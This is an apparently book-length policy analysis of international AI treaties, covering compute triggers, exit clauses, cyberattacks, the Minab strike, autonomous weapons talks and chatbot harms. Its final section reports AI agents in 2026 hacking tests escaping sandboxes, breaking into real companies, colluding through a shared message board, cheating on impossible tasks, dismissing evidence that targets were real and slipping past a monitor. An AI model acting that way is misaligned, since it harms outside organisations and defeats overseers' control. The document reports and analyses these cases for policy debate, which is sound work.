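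Early rules may also target the wrong technology. Limits written in 2015 would probably not have been about large language models. To deal with this, the book's draft treaty lets the head of its inspectorate change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. This works only if dangerous systems still depend on training compute.

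These drawbacks are central to the criticism of Plan A from people who expect slow progress. Some readers of the plan objected that a slowdown would postpone useful inventions while ageing populations and other problems got worse. One said that if governments had slowed AI a decade ago, biologists would not have AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another replied that AlphaFold does only one job, and that a treaty could leave such systems unrestricted. The MIRI draft would allow research on applications like this, but AlphaFold also relied on general advances in neural networks, which limits broad enough to stop superintelligence might have slowed.

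Others worried that if superintelligence never came, governments would still have acquired the power to inspect data centres and decide who could train a model. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that preparing for superintelligence and treating AI as a normal technology call for opposite policies. Restricting AI to a few closely watched developers might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the restriction would concentrate the market and weaken society's defences against ordinary misuse. Spreading AI widely would strengthen those defences and make the market less concentrated, but it might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A compromise could therefore fail both to contain a superintelligence and to protect society from ordinary misuse.

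The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that Plan A commits governments to too much in advance. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that companies would be free to solve alignment in their own ways, while regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research practices. A commenter on that reply attributed almost all of the dispute to disagreement over whether artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are real possibilities. If they are not, much of the plan has no purpose. Scott Alexander largely accepts this in *Introducing Plan A*, writing that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

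Unnecessary restrictions would matter to the people who had to live with them, but the losses could be modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the plan's initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. They also argue that AI frozen at its present level would still change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. In the scenario, the American government acts only after several alarming incidents, so the slowdown would never begin if progress were slow and those incidents never happened.

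A long slowdown has another drawback. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that chips and software would pile up in more and more countries during the 2030s, so if the deal broke down, a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. This could make the slowdown worse than doing nothing for someone who thinks an ordinary race would probably go well, though it adds little danger if such a race would probably end in disaster anyway.

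### Agreeing on triggers

Governments can agree on what would trigger limits without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. If one government expects it in 2029 and another in 2060, they could still sign a treaty today under which strict limits begin when an AI system can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. The first government would expect the limits to start soon, while the second would expect decades without them, during which it would pay only for monitoring.

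A trigger has to leave enough time to act. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and states need six months to confirm that a system has reached the trigger and to impose limits, horizons will have roughly tripled by the time the limits begin. The parties would therefore have to set the trigger at about a third of the level they want to avoid. They would also need a more precise measure than any available today. At the current pace, the range of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra cites represents about 13 months of progress, and a government that wanted to delay could argue throughout that time that the trigger had not been met.

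People who expect different timelines may also prefer different triggers for limits. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology might accept limits once it had raised economic growth above 10 per cent a year or unemployment above 20 per cent. Such figures are hard to dispute and would rarely cause a false alarm. But a company could use a dangerous system for its own research before the wider economy changed much, so people who fear a rapid advance would consider these triggers far too late.

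Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). A project that passed a set amount of training compute would come under strict oversight, with audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

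The compute threshold is easy to check, but the decision to pause is a judgement about risk, and the treaty deals with disagreement by naming in advance who decides. The institutes would need new powers, though, since the British one currently tests models only if companies consent. They are also national bodies, so each might hesitate to stop its own country's leading company.

The book's draft treaty gives a similar power to a single international agency. If monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could pause any training run that developers have to report and decide when the work could resume. But members would already have accepted the cap of 10²⁴, so this power would tighten existing limits. It would not win over a government that wanted no limits until there was clear evidence of danger.

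Finke favours limits on compute, with rules for relaxing them, over limits based directly on capabilities, such as a ban on systems that can replicate themselves or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Capability limits might never need relaxing, because they would affect only the systems people fear. But nobody has defined capability levels in a way that a determined developer couldn't get round, for example by training a model to do badly on the test.

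### When the limits should end

An exit condition matters even more to people with long timelines, since they expect to live under any early limits for longer. Finke examined how an agreement might end, assuming that China and the members of NATO had signed a cap on training compute. In this scenario, the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Relaxing the agreement means raising the cap, probably in several steps.

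Finke surveyed START and its successor, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone agreements. None specifies how its members would know that it had achieved its purpose and could end. They mainly set rules for a state that wants to leave early. Several allow withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on those grounds in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

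Finke then judges seven options by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only once the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

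| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
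| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only option that Finke grades high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. A council of experts could decide when the risk was low enough, though governments might not accept its judgement, especially if they cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI. The parties could instead require a model that withstands attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke cites an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking one system and none succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

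An absence of incidents is easier to check but is weaker evidence, because a good record under the limits does not show that more capable systems would be safe without them. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off would probably care more about being able to leave an agreement.

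Finke recommends four months' notice for early withdrawal. Finke argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

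The 12-month period in the MIRI draft has nearly the opposite purpose. It protects the members that stay, whereas Finke wants a worried member to be able to leave before a rival overtakes it. The four-month period is justified only if the construction figure is right, and faster building would call for a shorter one. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

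The final recommendation is a five-year agreement with limits in force from the start. During the five years, the members set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke postpones only the exit conditions, not the limits.

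Someone who does not know when superintelligence will arrive could reasonably accept an agreement that lasts only a few years and makes states reconsider with better evidence. It is less suitable for someone confident that the date is distant. If superintelligence is due in 2060, the agreement could expire in the 2030s, after years of limits on useful systems and long before the danger it was meant to prevent. Because the term is short, a government that wants the limits gone also has a reason to reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire.

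## Grounds that do not need loss of control

Someone confident that people will always be able to correct or stop AI can still want limits on it, because people can do great harm with systems that obey them. A criminal can use an obedient model to break into a hospital's computers, and an army can use one to pick targets faster than officers can check them. Some of these harms have already happened, so an advocate who cites them has less to prove about the future. But it is harder to use them to argue for a treaty on frontier AI. A harm may justify limits on how people use AI, on how capable it may become, or only on superintelligence. It justifies a treaty only if a country cannot protect itself by restraining its own companies and agencies.

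### Cyberattacks

According to Miotti, the Trump administration responded to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, with an executive order setting up voluntary pre-release reviews of AI models. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. This did not last, and Anthropic now offers a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

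It is unclear how much Mythos proved. General Rudd said that it broke into classified systems within hours, but not what access it started with, whether anyone was defending the systems, or how long a skilled human team would have taken. People also disagree about what kind of danger Mythos poses. Miotti treats it as a step towards systems that nobody controls, whereas export controls make sense only if the danger depends on who uses the model.

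In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes American and British agencies, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The reason may be that the patches were working or that the warning was early.

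By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed to help organisations test their own defences, and running it on cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or about eight times the daily rate (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). However, the Japanese figure covers breaches of every kind, and AI's role in them is partly suspected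 rather than confirmed.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. If so, the obvious remedy is better security, which does not require a treaty. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) accordingly calls for urgent investment in resilience.

The effect of this remedy depends on how many organisations adopt it. Suppose good practice stops 95 per cent of attacks, that nobody followed it before, and that attacks increase eightfold. Successful attacks would fall to 40 per cent of their earlier number if every organisation now followed it, but rise to about 4.2 times that number if only half did. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, which suggests that many still fall well short of good practice.

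The November finding may also soon be out of date. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the British government's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaw. Attackers who can find new flaws depend less on victims failing to fix old ones. The agency's advice was still defensive, to connect fewer systems to the internet and patch them faster.

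The risk of cyberattacks is a reason to limit who can use a dangerous model. States could require developers to test models for hacking ability before release and to restrict access to the most capable ones. A good reason to make this rule international is that if a company in one country publishes a model's weights, attackers everywhere can download them, and nobody can take them back. A national rule gives defenders only as much time as foreign developers need to catch up. If open models elsewhere match a withheld model after six months, defenders have six months to fix the flaws it could exploit.

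None of this supports a ban on training such models, because defenders need them to find flaws before attackers do. But restricting access does not help if somebody steals the model, and RAND found that companies could not currently secure their models against the most capable state hackers. If the theft of a model would be disastrous, there is a case for not training it until its developer can protect it, however obedient the model is. This case for limiting capability is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, because a vaccine takes months and has to reach millions of people, while a software maker can sometimes issue a patch within hours.

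### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

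The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike is outdated intelligence. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence on it. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system that Palantir supplies to the American military, recommended the site as a target.

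It is much less clear how far AI was to blame. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the case. The article relays Bloomberg's account, in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts alongside over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired American general, a human made the final decision. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

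An outdated record could have misled a human analyst too, but AI may have made the mistake more likely by speeding up the work. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Many people would have worked on them in parallel, but at that pace an officer has less time to check whether the record of a building is current.

The Minab strike therefore supports limits on how armies use AI to choose targets, such as a minimum standard of human checking and a rule against relying on old intelligence. It gives weaker support to a ban on autonomous weapons, because a treaty limited to those weapons would not have covered the strike if Petraeus is right that a person made the decision. A treaty that required meaningful human control might have covered it, if the person who approved the target had no real opportunity to check it. The treaty's wording matters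 because the Future of Life Institute cites "accidental school strikes" among its reasons for a treaty.

### The campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus. In September 2026 more than 70 states said they were willing to negotiate a binding instrument. The following month 50 of them, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for a strict mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, describes their plan for experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and then submit a draft. The United States preferred to leave controls to individual states, in line with existing humanitarian law. Britain did not support the call either.

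The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, supporters had given up the protocol for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

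The conference agreed to two more years of talks, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she accepted that it might also be seen less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which had co-sponsored the New York forum in September, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Activists blamed both Russia and the United States, but the objections that Løvold reports from the last night came from Russia.

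Supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, without a Russian veto. Governments did this for the 1997 treaty banning landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Those treaties bind their members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

The outcome suggests that less speculative grounds may not make agreement easy. These weapons already exist in some form, the proposed limit was narrow, and most states at the conference wanted it. It failed because some military powers thought they would gain more by keeping their options open. The two-state game described earlier shows why. A weapon that mainly endangers other people leaves the risk of a shared catastrophe close to zero. When that risk is zero, a state that expects its rival to hold back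 gets 100 for racing and only 60 for restraint. Miotti and Browne can reply that superintelligence is different, because no state would gain from an AI that nobody controlled. But someone who thinks AI will stay under control cannot give this reply.

Even a successful treaty banning autonomous weapons would do little to restrict frontier AI. The software that lets a drone recognise vehicles can run on a small chip, so the ban would not need a cap on training compute, and a cap would not stop such drones from being built.

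### Harm to users

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

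If they are true, they support limits on how companies design and sell chatbots: age checks, tests of how a model responds to a suicidal user, and liability when a company ignores the results. They do not support a limit on capability, since a less capable chatbot might respond worse to a suicidal user.

They also give little support to a treaty. When Anthropic considered pausing, its problem was that careless competitors would carry on and endanger everyone. A state that protects its own teenagers from a chatbot, by contrast, gets most of the benefit even if no other state does the same. It can sue or fine a company that does business there, or order it to change its product, without China's cooperation. Small countries may have less power over a foreign company, but they can copy a larger market's rules or adopt them jointly.

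Some harms to individuals cross borders. A country that bans AI-generated images of child sexual abuse still receives them if another country allows people to make them. Governments could reasonably agree to ban and prosecute making such images everywhere, while restricting general-purpose models only as much as necessary to stop them from producing the images.

### Concentrated power and lost jobs

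Anyone who wants to seize power in a democracy needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI that replaced them would obey whoever controlled it. The danger grows as AI becomes more capable and obedient, so solving alignment could make it worse. Katzke and Futerman therefore count the overthrow of democracy as a separate risk from loss of control.

Advocates of red lines cite a dispute in which the American defence department asked Anthropic to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Whatever the legal merits, the dispute shows that a company's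 terms of use are a weak safeguard against a determined government, although it does not show that the department was planning mass surveillance.

A national law would be a more direct remedy than a treaty, and Senate Democrats have proposed writing Anthropic's two restrictions into American law. But a government that wants the power to watch everyone has no reason to limit itself at home, let alone to let foreign inspectors in. A treaty can help if a government signs it while still respecting the limit and a later government finds it hard to withdraw. The danger that one country could use obedient superintelligence to dominate the rest is a stronger reason for international limits. Every other country has an interest in preventing that, and none can do so just by regulating its own companies.

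As Carlsmith warns, limits can themselves concentrate power. A ban on superintelligence carries less of this risk than a system that licenses a few developers, provided it also covers governments and their armed forces. Someone whose main fear is tyranny should therefore be wary of any treaty that exempts military projects.

The evidence on jobs is still weak. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired and consider AI a possible cause. Even if AI were the whole cause, each government could choose its own response, such as taxes, retraining or income support. A country that slowed AI adoption on its own might lose business to others, but so might a country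 that sets a high minimum wage, and countries do that without a treaty.

With superintelligence, some people might keep their jobs because AI was scarce or customers preferred a human, but most could no longer count on employers needing them. In Plan A, the government deals with this by paying everyone a dividend. People would then depend on whoever controlled the AI to keep paying, so mass unemployment would make concentrated power more dangerous.

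### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to build an international agreement on these harms is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement and an independent body to implement them. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent scientists and politicians had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. Three nonprofits organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

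The signers were worried about engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation and unemployment, as well as loss of control. They suggested several red lines without committing to any. These differ in whether the case for them depends on loss of control and in how much each country needs others to comply.

| Suggested red line | Does the harm require AI to escape control? | Why a country would need others to comply |
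|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No | Armies try to match their rivals |
| AI in nuclear warfare | No | A mistaken launch would kill people abroad |
| Design of biological weapons | No | Epidemics cross borders |
| AI-generated images of child sexual abuse | No | The images cross borders |
| AI that impersonates people | No | Some fraud comes from abroad |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | Weak reason: governments mostly do this to their own people |
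| AI that copies itself without permission | Mostly yes | The copies could spread to any country |

Only the last of these is mainly about control. Someone who thinks AI will always obey could support the rest, though the reasons for making them international vary widely. The call's flexibility helped it attract signatures, but left governments with the difficult task of deciding what each ban covers. A ban on "mass surveillance", for example, could cover every camera network that recognises faces, or only a system that tracks an entire population.

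The American government rejected the general approach within days. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. He was objecting to who would make the rules, so more evidence of harm would not address his objection. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a set of red lines, and in Geneva they had declined to start negotiating one of the narrowest. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of military AI that same month, but two leaders can commit to that without accepting an international body.

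### Use, capability or superintelligence

For most of these harms, a limit on use is enough. An army can own a capable AI system and keep a human in charge of its weapons, and a company can sell a chatbot that responds properly to a suicidal teenager. A ban on building the underlying model would also prevent these harms, but it would block all of the model's other uses.

Limits on use stop working when nobody can identify or restrain the users. A government can punish its own army for breaking a rule, but not an unknown group with a stolen model. A limit on capability becomes reasonable if a single misuse could kill huge numbers of people and there is no quick defence. AI that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would qualify. Present cyberattacks do not qualify if good security stops nearly all of them. Models that find new flaws by themselves would strengthen the case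 for a limit. Even then, if developers could reliably remove the dangerous abilities without holding back the rest, a state would be justified in limiting only those abilities.

Concentrated power and mass unemployment could justify a limit on superintelligence itself. A person who fears them could sign the 2025 statement without believing that AI would ever disobey, but would want a different condition for lifting the prohibition. Proof that developers could control superintelligence would not reassure them, because control would let someone use its power. They would care more about the statement's demand for public support, and would also want to know who would own the system and who could overrule the owner. If states could agree on ownership and oversight, they might prefer to build superintelligence jointly, so these fears support a prohibition only while no such agreement is credible.

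These two grounds also lose much of the advantage of not relying on loss of control. The cyberattacks and the deaths at Minab have happened, but they support only fairly narrow limits. Nobody has yet used superintelligence to seize a country or put most of its people out of work. A case for prohibition on these two grounds therefore depends on predictions about how capable AI will become and how governments will behave, which critics can also call speculative.

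## AI agents that broke out of tests, and what they prove

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the computers of real companies. An agent here is an AI model that can use software tools and work through many steps by itself. Advocates of limits cite these cases as evidence about loss of control, because nobody had told the agents to attack those companies. The cases could support three claims: that developers cannot reliably contain their models, that models pursue a task past the limits set for it, or that models would resist people who tried to stop them. Someone arguing to prohibit superintelligence most needs the claim about resistance.

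### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet.

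According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied their software. They found other people's login details exposed on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they used some of them to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of its systems, took passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

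Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own model on 20 July, after an alert about its research systems. It had missed earlier chances. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to similar activity, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents overloaded the software service. Engineers discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

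OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their task.

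Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents quickly worked out how to generate the hidden data without exploiting the flaw. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

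OpenAI concluded that this was "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", caused by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But it also found that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during training.

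METR's investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

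### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three break-ins found among 141,006 test runs. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that the search had missed.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had instructed each model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. It had also told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet available. The instructions did not state which systems the model could attack, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

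| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Mostly assumed they belonged to the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
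| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks. The Opus 4.6 session ended only when the model ran out of computing budget, according to SecurityWeek.

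Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information about where they were. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Its second assessment found "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

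Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 did better, going ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

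Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four cases to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. The finding about concealment is limited, however, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A model can therefore defeat a monitor without intending to. These findings come from Anthropic's assessment of its own products, though it has agreed to a separate investigation by METR.

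A fifth case came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran a hacking exercise with Mythos 5, again with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A misconfiguration cannot explain those actions, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

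### Other companies and ordinary tasks

Two more developers have confirmed similar break-ins during tests. A Meta model entered another company's systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Carelessness at one company can't fully explain incidents involving four developers.

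Hacking tests are unusual because the agent's job is to break into something. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, separate from the earlier incidents. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed fee or access-code requirements for data, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

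In one case, researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted the tip form, indicating that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later. Safeguards against hacking would probably not have prevented this, because the model only filled in a form.

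Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That explanation fits the Philadelphia case less well, because nothing in the published account suggests that a restriction blocked the model. The simpler explanation is that the model carried out a vague instruction without taking into account that the page was real.

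### Lost control or finished the job

The Future of Life Institute draws the broadest conclusion. In *Statement*, a response to the September 2026 debates at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) wrote that AI companies "have already lost control of their products". Whether this is true depends on how loss of control is defined. For nearly two weeks in July, OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents, which may meet the European Union's broad definition. The stricter definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI had such a path. Once it understood what was happening, it stopped the test, and within days it had shut down the research model. Its staff could also have stopped the test in June, but they saw no reason to.

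Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about AI's social effects at Stanford, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argues that the OpenAI system, once free, "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results", which he thinks shows that it had no goals of its own. But he was writing the day after OpenAI's first announcement, and the detailed investigations came five weeks later. In that announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately reduced the safeguards and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

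Those investigations contradict part of Kaplan's account. Many of the agents could not finish their assigned task because it was impossible. A large group of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR thinks something outside the test probably shut them down before they could submit an answer. Some agents had also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that helped other agents cheat. OpenAI had not asked for that, but it had trained its models to work together in other settings, and the habit may have come from that training.

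Kaplan is still right that everything the agents are known to have done served the aim of passing the test, for themselves or for one another. But this is less reassuring than he suggests, because the agents did not need a purpose of their own to attack an unrelated company. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* takes a position between Kaplan's and Aguirre's, describing an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended and was hard to contain.

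### Containment, persistence and resistance

There is strong evidence that containment is weak. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that was working as designed except for an unknown flaw, and Anthropic failed to notice an open connection for months. Both companies specialise in AI and had good reason to prevent these failures. Detection was also weak. The victim of OpenAI's agents noticed before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing old records.

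How often agents break out seems to depend heavily on opportunity. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Anthropic thought the model might have been able to reach the internet. When the British institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 a connection, about one run in five caused trouble. The two counts use different standards of harm, so they aren't exactly comparable. At OpenAI, more than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, but most of the tens of thousands of agents the company had launched never used the board.

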